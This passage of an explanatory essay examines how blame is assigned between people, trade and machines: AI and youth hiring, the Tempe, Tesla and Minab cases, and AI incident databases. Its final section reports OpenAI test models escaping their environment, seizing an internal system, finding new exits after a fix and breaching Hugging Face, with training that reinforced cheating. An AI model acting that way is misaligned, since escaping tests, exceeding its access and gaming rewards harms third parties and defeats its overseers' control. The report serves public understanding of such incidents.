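The Vietnam War had also increased military spending and drawn many young men into the armed forces. Black workers were still about twice as likely as white workers to be unemployed. The economist Charles Killingsworth argued that many men with little education had stopped looking for work, so the unemployment figures no longer counted them. The commission had proposed a minimum income for families and public jobs for people the economy left behind, but the minimum income never became law.

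### Why people blame trade

Public opinion has also tended to overlook machines because people blame foreigners. In *(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss*, Mutz (2021) ran two experiments, one with a nationally representative sample. Mutz concluded that as of 2018, public discussion in America attributed lost factory jobs mainly to trade. Changing which cause participants held responsible had important consequences for their opinions.

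In *Misattributed Blame?* (2022), the political scientist Nicole Wu matched the occupations of respondents to the 2016 American National Election Studies, a large national survey, to estimates of how easily computers could do those jobs. People in jobs at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade and to want less immigration. Across the whole labour force, the coefficient linking risk to opposition to trade was 0.67. It fell to 0.31 after Wu allowed for party, age, education, import competition and how easily an employer could move the work abroad. For immigration, it fell from 0.49 to 0.38. All four coefficients were statistically significant.

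The same analysis found no significant link between automation risk and wanting the government to discourage outsourcing, which is a little odd, since outsourcing is the part of globalisation that most directly moves jobs abroad. The evidence is also a correlation in a single survey, so workers in routine jobs may dislike trade for reasons that Wu's controls did not capture. But their dislike of trade fits what Hart and Honoré said about causes. People can resent the deliberate choice of a politician who signs a trade deal or an employer who moves a factory, while a gradual improvement in machinery soon looks normal.

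Telling people that automation threatens jobs may not change their policy views. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) describes three studies in which Baobao Zhang, then at MIT, told people about this threat. They did not change their views on trade or immigration. The Berkman Klein Center (2019) at Harvard reports that they also did not become more likely to support policies that would prepare workers for the change. Mutz's intervention was more direct, because it changed which cause people blamed for lost jobs. Zhang's participants could accept that automation was a threat and still object to immigration for other reasons.

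The explanation people get also depends on which newspapers they read. Brutger and Guisinger (2021) compared how newspapers covered General Motors' plan to close several plants. Local papers gave more space to workers and unions, financial papers focused on government policy and the company's savings, and political outlets wrote about President Trump's promises to save such jobs.

Job losses can be called misattributed only if their true cause is known, and researchers disagree about why American factory jobs disappeared. In a well-known estimate, Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues found that competition from Chinese imports eliminated between 2.0 and 2.4 million US jobs from 1999 to 2011. The economist Susan Houseman has argued that the case for automation as the main cause relies on productivity figures inflated by the inclusion of the computer industry. People who blamed trade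 may have overstated a real cause and ignored another.

The public may not overlook AI as it overlooked industrial robots. AI has famous products and companies, and 62% of French people already think it puts jobs at risk, according to a 2025 survey cited in the French Treasury (DG Trésor) paper *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026). If hiring falls for several reasons at once, AI could get too much of the blame.

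### How economists look for an AI effect

Nobody can observe how many people would have jobs if generative AI did not exist, so economists compare occupations. They estimate how much of each occupation's work a language model could do, which they call its exposure. They check whether employment or hiring in the more exposed occupations has fallen behind the rest since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

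The best-known study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first released in 2025 and updated in August 2026. It uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, and divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. With November 2022 set at 100, employment ended at about 89 in the most exposed groups and 110 in the others, and the study's headline figure of 19% is the difference as a share of 110.

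Several details suggest that AI is a cause. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, so a general slump in those occupations would not explain the pattern. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work. The gap has also grown, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% a year later.

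But other changes also affected these occupations in the same years. The Fed began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Employers who had learned to manage people remotely could also move work abroad more easily. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tested some of these explanations by repeating their comparison of the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, each time controlling for another difference between them.

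| What the comparison allows for | Employment growth of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 18 percentage points lower |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points lower |
| Working from home | 15 points lower |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 points lower |
| All three | 8 points lower, which is not statistically different from zero |

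Controlling for interest rates barely changes the gap in this test, but controlling for education halves it. Language models are best at the kind of knowledge people learn in college. If AI is the cause, its effect should appear in jobs that need degrees, so controlling for education may remove part of that effect along with the confounder. If graduates are struggling for some other reason, the control is correct and the effect of AI is much smaller. The payroll data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and say that they do not estimate a causal effect.

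Iscenko and Millet (2026) object to the timing. They found that job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of that year, before generative AI could plausibly have had an effect. In their view, employment fell later because employers had stopped replacing people who left. Fortune (2026) reported that Google economists were among the study's critics. Google sells AI, but anyone with the same job advertisement data could check the dates.

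This objection explains how the gap opened better than it explains why the gap kept widening. A hiring freeze that began in early 2022 should have worn off by 2026, unless something prolonged it. The Stanford economists add that by November 2022 the exposed occupations had only returned to about their pre-pandemic position, so the later decline was more than a correction for overhiring.

Government data give some support to both sides. *You're (not) Hired*, a 2026 US Census Bureau paper, found that when ChatGPT came out, hiring of early-career workers dropped abruptly compared with hiring of older workers in the same industries. It also estimated that unexpected changes in interest rates might explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment through mid-2025, but higher rates could not explain how quickly hiring fell at the most exposed firms.

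### Why a gap is not a national total

The 19% gap cannot be turned into a number of jobs that AI has destroyed, as the Stanford figures show. Of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, about 57 were in the two most exposed groups of occupations and 43 were in the others. By June 2026 the first group had shrunk to about 51 and the second had grown to about 47, for a total of 98.

If the less exposed occupations show what would have happened everywhere without AI, the exposed occupations would have grown by 10% to about 63, the total would have been 110, and AI eliminated 12 jobs for every 100 at the start. But young people who could not find work in exposed occupations may have taken jobs in the others. Part of the growth in the less exposed occupations would then be a result of AI, and treating it as normal growth would exaggerate the loss. In the extreme case, both groups would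 have shrunk by 2% without AI, and AI would have moved people between occupations without reducing the total number of jobs. The data are consistent with both extremes and with any loss in between.

A comparison between groups also misses effects that both groups share. If AI made the whole economy richer and raised hiring everywhere, or made every employer more cautious, the gap between the groups would stay the same.

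Coverage of a French study soon dropped these qualifications. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (Banque de France, October 2026), examined permanent contracts from January 2019 to March 2026. Among people aged 21 to 29, permanent hires had fallen since November 2022 by 28% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reported that the gap was about 21 points for this age group but 3.8 points for an older one.

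Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reported about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year among young people in exposed occupations. Rahmoune (2026), in *Alerte sur l'emploi des jeunes* on the technology site Clubic, covered the same study under a headline that said AI had destroyed 75,000 permanent contracts a year in France. The study measured a fall in hiring, which does not always mean a loss of jobs. The number of permanent contracts that ended also fell, by 23% among young people in the exposed occupations and by 6% in the least exposed ones, and employers need fewer replacements when fewer people leave. Firms that reported using AI intensively had about as many employees as other firms.

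### Three countries, three headlines

Statistics Canada reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion in November 2026, finding little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

| | United States | France | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
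| Source | Stanford economists, using payroll records | Banque de France and HEC Paris | Statistics Canada |
| What they measured | Number of workers aged 22 to 25 | Permanent hires aged 21 to 29 | Hiring of young people |
| More exposed jobs | Down 11% | Down 28% | Down |
| Less exposed jobs | Up 10% | Down 7.5% | Also down |
| Effect on total employment or hiring | No sign of widespread displacement | No clear fall in total employment | No broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring |

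The studies' findings differ less than their headlines suggest. None found a large fall in total employment that it could attribute to AI, and all found that young people were having trouble. In France and Canada, hiring fell even in jobs that AI can hardly do, so something besides AI was reducing it. The findings differ mainly on how much worse conditions are in exposed jobs than in others. The Stanford sample may overstate this gap for the United States, because large firms and exposed occupations make up more of the sample than of the economy as a whole, and national surveys show a smaller gap.

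Another test, from the 1960s debate, is whether an industry's output and employment fall together, as they should if weak demand is the main problem. INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, reported that employment in computer programming had begun to fall over the previous two years in both France and the United States, while the value the industry produced was rising. That pattern does not fit weak demand. It fits AI, but it would also fit companies finding that they could manage without the extra people they had hired in 2021.

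### What employers say about layoffs

Employers know more than economists about why they cut a particular job, but they also have reasons to favour some explanations over others. Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month. American employers have laid off or dismissed roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month in recent years, so the layoffs attributed to AI are around 0.3% of the total.

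The figure could be too high because of "AI washing," the practice of blaming AI for layoffs that a company would have made anyway. Chief executives who say that AI now does the work can present cuts as progress, which investors may reward, instead of admitting that sales are weak or that they hired too many people. If the company sells AI, the claim also advertises its product. The French Treasury paper says that the first redundancies attributable to AI are mainly in finance and IT, but that firms sometimes use AI as a cover for other reasons. Gizmodo also reports accusations that companies have used AI as a scapegoat.

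A company that honestly attributes layoffs to AI can mean several things. It may have replaced people with software that already does their work, or it may expect that software soon will. It may also be cutting staff to pay for data centres. In that last case, AI passes the counterfactual test because the layoffs would not have happened without it, but it has not taken over anyone's tasks.

The figure could also be too low, because employers who worry about unions, politicians or the morale of their remaining staff may avoid mentioning AI. Employers planning large layoffs in New York have to notify the state in advance, and since March 2025 the form has asked whether technological innovation or automation is a reason. Bloomberg reported in early 2026 that none of the companies that had filed since then had said yes. These answers may be truthful, but they contrast sharply with what executives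 tell investors. Companies gain nothing by ticking the box, and doing so could attract regulators or reporters.

A more serious weakness is that both the form and the Goldman count measure layoffs, whereas the research finds that the change is mostly in hiring. Stanford's payroll records show no rise in the rate at which exposed young workers leave their jobs. An Irish government report quoted by Gizmodo also found that employers had adjusted to AI mainly by hiring fewer people, with little displacement of existing workers. The global chairman of PwC, the accounting and consulting firm, said that because of AI it had dropped a plan to hire 100,000 people by 2026.

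People who never get hired receive no redundancy notice, and they usually cannot tell which employer would otherwise have hired them, or why it did not. A graduate who sends out 200 applications without success may blame the economy, the university or a lack of ability. There will be no obvious group of victims to demand an inquiry, and employers will have nothing to declare on a form about layoffs. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would partly address this. It would require large companies to tell the Department of Labor how many people they had laid off and how many positions they had left unfilled because of AI, though the companies themselves would decide which of these to attribute to AI.

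### What central bankers say

Central bankers have mostly treated AI as a contributing factor. In September 2025 Jerome Powell, as chair of the Federal Reserve, said AI was having some effect on young graduates' prospects but was not the main cause, a view he described as partly a guess. European officials have been similarly cautious since. The ECB staff analysis *AI and the US Labour Market* reports a muted effect on total employment so far but growing evidence of harm to junior workers in highly exposed occupations.

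Some 7,000 French firms surveyed by the Banque de France in early 2026 expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years (Genre and Parpais). But in a euro-area survey discussed by the Banque de France (2026), manufacturing and services firms that used AI more heavily tended to expect faster growth in their own employment. These results are compatible, because companies that are doing well may adopt AI sooner and may take business from competitors that then shrink, so heavy users could grow while total employment fell.

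Central banks have a stake in which cause is chosen. If higher interest rates stopped employers from hiring graduates, the Fed is partly responsible and can help by cutting rates. If AI is the cause, rate cuts would help less and might mostly raise prices, an argument Martin made about rate cuts in 1961. A Fed that wanted to avoid blame would therefore stress AI. Powell did not, which makes his assessment somewhat more credible.

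A recession would make AI's part in job losses much harder to see. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that since the 1980s, almost all of the decline in American routine jobs, such as clerical and assembly work, happened in or around recessions. Employers seem to put off replacing people until sales fall, and then not hire them back. If they do the same with AI, the recession will be the trigger and AI one of the underlying conditions, and most people who lose their jobs will probably blame the recession.

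Economists would then have to wait for the recovery to separate the effects of AI from those of weak demand. If spending recovers and employers rehire young workers in exposed occupations, weak demand will be enough to explain most of the loss, as it was for most of the unemployment of the early 1960s. If output recovers and those jobs do not come back, AI will be a much stronger explanation, although employers could also have moved the work abroad.

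## When a person and a machine both fail, which is blamed?

A death gives investigators an event to examine, unlike a graduate's failure to find work. When an automated system plays a part in a death, there is usually a person involved who could have prevented it, such as a driver, an operator or an officer who approved what the software suggested. Often the harm required both the machine and the person to fail, so the counterfactual test identifies both failures as causes, and people still have to decide whom or what to blame.

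The person nearest the controls is often blamed, even when they had only limited control over what the automated system did. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had only an indirect and misleading reading of the water level, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about a clogged pipe that helped start the accident, and had kept the reactor running. Less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed human error in a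 front-page headline. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been minor.

In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot had handed control back to the pilots, and they had mishandled a recoverable stall. French investigators also faulted the crew's training and how the plane's systems presented information, but American headlines concentrated on the pilots. Elish traces part of this focus to the rules for certifying autopilots. Under those rules, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes badly, only the pilot can have failed.

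Sometimes the machine is blamed instead of the operator. In the mid-1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and a New York Times headline attributed them to a "Computer Mistake." Elish points out that the technicians could not see the machine had malfunctioned. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

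Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea about public perceptions, so they can't show how often operators take the blame or what courts do. Three later cases had different outcomes.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's operator sat at the wheel to watch the system and take over if necessary. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system to leave emergency braking to the operator and had switched off the automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, looked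 up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The Board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their inattention as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

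Unlike the people in the Three Mile Island control room, the operator could have seen the danger by looking at the road. The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But it also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had made such lapses more dangerous. Fortune (2019) reported that, less than five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of people in each test car to one, and that the unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. After the crash, Uber told the Board that its new software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before impact.

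Attentive driving or better software would probably have prevented the death, and Volvo's braking might have. The Board chose the operator's inattention as the cause because it was the factor that acted last and broke a rule, but it sent all six recommendations to organisations: two to federal regulators, two to Arizona, one to an association of state motor vehicle agencies and one to Uber. It seems to have thought that the institutions needed fixing, even though it regarded the operator as the cause.

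Blame had settled on her long before that. Within days, police had released video from inside the car, which television stations replayed. Elish quotes the Tempe police chief as saying that Uber would probably not be at fault but that the backup driver could face charges. No comparable footage showed the decisions to disable the brakes or remove the second operator. In March 2019, eight months before the Board finished its report, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

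The Board does not assign blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. Readers who do not know this could easily mistake "probable cause" for a verdict. The Tempe operator had more control than the people Elish's definition of a moral crumple zone describes, so she fits it only partly. But she was the only person prosecutors charged.

### A $243 million verdict against Tesla

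On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers within a lane and adjusts speed while the driver supervises. McGee dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

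In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) gives the full compensatory damages as $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla owed only its share of these. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which were not reduced by Tesla's share of the fault because they applied to Tesla alone.

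| | Full amount | What Tesla owed |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's parents | $59 million | 33%, or $19.5 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | 33%, or $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | All $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.6 million |

The driver was the dominant cause by share of fault, yet Tesla has to pay about $243 million, more than four-fifths of it as punishment. The jury's shares, 67% and 33%, add up to 100% because the law asks jurors to divide the fault that way. They are not attributable shares. The crash would probably not have happened if McGee had been watching the road, and the plaintiffs argued that it would not have happened if Tesla had designed Autopilot properly. If both claims are right, each factor has an attributable share close to 100%.

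Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. According to Newsio (2025), it argued that the compensatory damages should be at most $69 million, which would leave Tesla to pay about $23 million. Bloom refused, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, February 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

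Several outside parties filed briefs supporting Tesla in July 2026. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and stresses that the jury found the driver mainly responsible. That finding only weakly supports the claim about Tesla's conduct, because a company can behave very badly and still be less at fault than a driver who was looking for a phone.

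Tesla has a better argument about the evidence. According to Expert Institute, a company that finds expert witnesses for lawyers, Tesla complained that the plaintiffs relied on unrelated Autopilot crashes, public statements by its chief executive Elon Musk and allegations that it had mishandled data from the car. If the jurors were punishing Tesla for other crashes, the $200 million is a poor measure of its part in this one. But Musk's statements are relevant to what drivers believed the system could do, which matters if the plaintiffs' claim is that Tesla encouraged drivers to rely on it too much.

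The size of the punishment also depends on how the court uses Tesla's 33% share. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to cancel the judgment or at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. Three times the compensatory damages Tesla owes is about $128 million, which would reduce the whole judgment to about $170 million. Three times the full compensatory damages is $387 million, more than the jury awarded, so the cap would lower the award only if the court applies it to Tesla's share. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also filed a brief for Tesla, listed the appeal as pending in August 2026, and no ruling has been reported since.

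This verdict may not be typical. Juries in two California trials in 2023 found for Tesla, and the company has settled many other cases before a verdict. An article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), describes a confidential settlement in September 2026 over a Model S that hit a parked fire engine in California in 2023 with Autopilot on, killing the driver. Such settlements compensate families but leave the public with no official view of how much the driver and the system each contributed.

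### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a US air strike hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Estimates of the death toll range from about 150 to 180. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

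Critics were quick to suspect AI after the deadly strike on a school in Iran. The US military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and can suggest targets, and Anthropic's Claude summarises documents for the system. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, attributes the suspicion to reports that the military had used Claude in capturing the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and to a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target, Air Force Times reported.

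By then another explanation was available. On 11 March, the New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States at fault and pointed to outdated data. In a Washington Post report carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), two people confirmed the finding that the US military had probably hit the school. According to the legal site Just Security, the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as a military target because it had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base. The school had been separate from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016, and it had its own website. Futurism quotes officials as calling the bombing "human error" regardless of how the military had selected the target.

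Citing former officers and people familiar with parts of the campaign, Albergotti reported on 18 March that the people to blame were the thousands who gather intelligence and build target lists, but he also warned that human reviewers might not keep up as software compiled targets faster. In July, three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency," had ignored repeated warnings in the Pentagon's own software to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

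In October, a Bloomberg investigation brought attention back to AI. As EconoTimes summarises it, people involved in the military's internal review said that Maven had included the site, still wrongly labelled, among those it recommended for the first day. Some staff had trusted its recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software had ordered or carried out the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, said that month that he believed a person had made the final decision, which is consistent with Bloomberg's reporting.

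These accounts mostly rest on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon has published nothing to confirm or correct them. In July, lawmakers demanded that it release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). KEYT carried a CNN report that the military had not ordered the broader review by analysts that almost always follows such a strike. In October, officials reportedly planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections, a plan that Common Dreams covered critically in *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The elections took place on 3 November, and nobody had reported a release by the end of that month.

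The main official finding so far is therefore the UN mission's conclusion that there are reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, namely an attack on a civilian object. It concerns US responsibility and does not settle what part the software played.

### Two databases, two answers

Researchers and officials increasingly rely on public databases of AI incidents, events in which an AI system's operation or use led, or allegedly led, to harm. The entry for Minab in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is titled *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran*. According to its summary on 19 March 2026, an AI system, "reportedly Claude," caused the error that killed 165 to 180 civilians. Yet the monitor classified the event as a hazard, its term for something that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so.

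The monitor uses AI to produce its summaries and classifications, and the OECD warns that they are not its official views. The explanation of the label matches, almost word for word, the monitor's note on an Italian article about Anthropic's court case against the Pentagon, which involved no deaths. The summary resembles a different article in the same entry that did blame Claude for the strike. The software seems to have grouped articles about the two subjects, then taken the label from the court case coverage and the summary from the strike coverage. By mid-March, several news organisations had reported the explanation about outdated data, but it appears in the entry only as a remark about old maps.

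The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* was more careful. As of late August 2026, its description said that the school may have been mistaken for a military site because of old data, and that the campaign had used Maven. One of its two attached articles is a Guardian piece arguing that AI was wrongly blamed. But the entry's machine-made classification lists AI as the main cause and files the event under AI that lacks capability or robustness. The form calls for the entity presented as the main cause of the risk, and a single answer leaves no room for a mixture of old records, rushed officers and software.

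A count of deaths based on the OECD's labels would leave out Minab, while one based on the other database's classification would attribute at least 150 more deaths to AI. Neither total would reflect what the press had reported by the summer. The databases' editors can change the entries, and a published Pentagon report would give them better evidence. Until the entries change, researchers who download and count them will be relying on an early explanation.

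### Was it human error or AI?

The outdated label passes the counterfactual test easily, since the military would have had no reason to attack a building it knew to be a school. The ignored warnings also pass, if the CNN report is right. The software's part is harder to judge. Albergotti's sources thought that the compound was probably already on a list that the United States had built up over decades, so the strike might have happened without AI. But *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the military hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, and Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. A slower campaign might have reached the school only after somebody had checked the label, or might not have reached it at all.

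There were also fewer people checking for risks to civilians. Allam (2026) reported in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Pentagon had ended its programme for reducing civilian harm in 2025. Zhang (2026) reported in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that the team doing this work at Central Command, which runs the war, shrank from ten people to one. Bloomberg reported that no civilian-harm specialist had assessed the school before the strike.

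Invented numbers show how the two changes combine. Suppose ten people work eight hours each to check a list of 100 sites, which gives them 48 minutes per site. If software lengthens the list to 1,000 sites, they have just under 5 minutes per site. If the team then shrinks to one person, that falls to about 29 seconds. Either rehiring the other nine or cutting the list back to 100 sites would bring the time back to about 5 minutes. Restoring the full 48 minutes would require both. The software has not malfunctioned, and the remaining reviewer may be working as hard as anyone could.

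"Human error, not AI" is a poor description here, because the software changed how likely people were to make the error and to miss it. The phrase is accurate if it means only that Maven did not invent the false label or order the strike. O'Connor cites former officials who say that the AI systems mostly worked as their makers had programmed them to, while people may have been unable to keep up. The rules for autopilots work in much the same way. If the software only makes suggestions, it can hardly be at fault, and whoever accepts a suggestion is responsible for any mistake.

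"Human error" also does not identify anyone in Minab. At Three Mile Island, the public could picture a few operators in a control room, but Albergotti blames thousands of analysts, which is close to saying that nobody in particular is responsible.

Some people have concluded that the military used too little AI. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search could have found the school. The Decoder describes a proposal for software to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). These checks may well catch outdated labels. But if the CNN report is right, the software was already warning officers about old intelligence, and they went ahead anyway.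 More warnings will help only if people have the time and the authority to stop. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a Washington hearing in September feared AI targeting could move faster than people can authenticate.

### Who investigates, who has the records and who can be punished

All three cases combined a machine's limits with human failings, but the blame went in different directions.

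| | Tempe | Key Largo | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigated | Police, prosecutors and the Safety Board | Lawyers for the victims, before a jury | The US military, and a UN mission from outside |
| Who held the main records | Uber, though police released video of the operator | Tesla | The Pentagon |
| Who faced punishment | The operator, in a criminal court | Tesla, in a civil court | Nobody, as far as the public knows |
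| Where most of the blame went | The operator | The driver for the crash, Tesla for the payment | Unnamed people and old data |

Investigators look for the kind of cause their work requires. Prosecutors needed somebody to charge, as they did after the flash crash, and an operator watching her phone is much easier to prosecute than a company that made a series of poor decisions. Lawyers seeking damages need a defendant who can pay. McGee had settled with the victims before the Miami trial, so Tesla was the only defendant and the victims' lawyers had good reason to investigate its design and advertising. The Pentagon is investigating its own strike, so it may benefit from an explanation that spreads the blame widely. Investigators for governments with a stake in the result can also disagree about how to divide blame between a person and a machine, as the American and Ethiopian investigators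 did over the pilots and software of the 737 MAX.

Which failures investigators can prove depends on the records they can get. A few seconds of video can show a driver's failure to pay attention. To show that a design made distraction more likely, an investigator needs engineering documents, software logs and data from earlier trips, most of which belong to the company. In the Tesla case, the company said it could not find data that the plaintiffs' expert later recovered from the car. The Safety Board could get evidence from Uber because Congress had given the board the power to investigate. Outsiders can learn what Maven recommended, and what its users did with the warnings, only if the Pentagon or somebody inside it tells them.

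Punishment tends to direct blame towards people and companies, since a court can't fine or imprison a program. But blaming the AI may suit an officer who wants to avoid discipline or a campaigner who wants limits on the technology, while blaming human error may suit the company that sells the software. Before the records are available, blaming the AI may be as mistaken as blaming the operator.

When a machine has no operator, people outside it can be blamed instead. Between 2015 and 2017, Google published reports of accidents involving its self-driving test cars, and attributed all but one to human drivers. Elish noticed that a surprising number were rear-end collisions. The drivers behind may have been careless, but the Google cars may also have been slower or more cautious than those drivers expected. Google had the sensor data and wrote the accident reports, while the other drivers had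 only their own accounts.

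## What was named as the cause of the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. It was clear within days that an AI system was responsible, whereas critics had blamed AI for the Minab strike before they had much evidence. People have argued instead about whose system it was and why it behaved that way.

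### Five days to find the owner

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks without a person directing each step. The company based this on more than 17,000 actions in its own records, but did not know which model was running the agent. It guessed that the model was either a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run without restrictions. In both cases, it assumed that somebody was attacking on purpose. Hugging Face thought the intrusion matched the "agentic attacker" the industry had forecast, and reported it to law enforcement.

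Both guesses were wrong. A government that had acted on them that week might have restricted open-weight models, which played no part in the intrusion and which Hugging Face was using to analyse it.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that its models had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own records. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the models involved were its own.

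That announcement said OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the alert on 19 July, but Hugging Face had disclosed the breach three days earlier, and OpenAI connected the two by comparing findings with Hugging Face. Without that disclosure, the two companies might have kept investigating the same event separately for some time.

### What OpenAI said in July and in August

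OpenAI's July account was mostly about the test. The company had been measuring how well its models could hack, had reduced their safeguards for that purpose, and said the models had become "hyperfocused" on finding a solution. The account did not mention earlier warnings or the models' training.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August alongside a longer technical report, reported that in late May an internal team had seen models reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July the security team found that models had taken control of an internal system, and it closed the gaps it had found. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the models had found another way out.

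The July repair shows how choosing a cause can go wrong inside a company, well before any inquiry. The security team treated a software flaw as the problem and fixed it, which is usually sensible. But the models were looking for flaws, so they were likely to find another. OpenAI says the leaders handling the repair did not know how significant the communication between the models was.

OpenAI also admitted that its training may have contributed. The company uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, and models sometimes earn the reward by cheating. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model, it found that elaborate cheating had become more common and that the training had then reinforced it.

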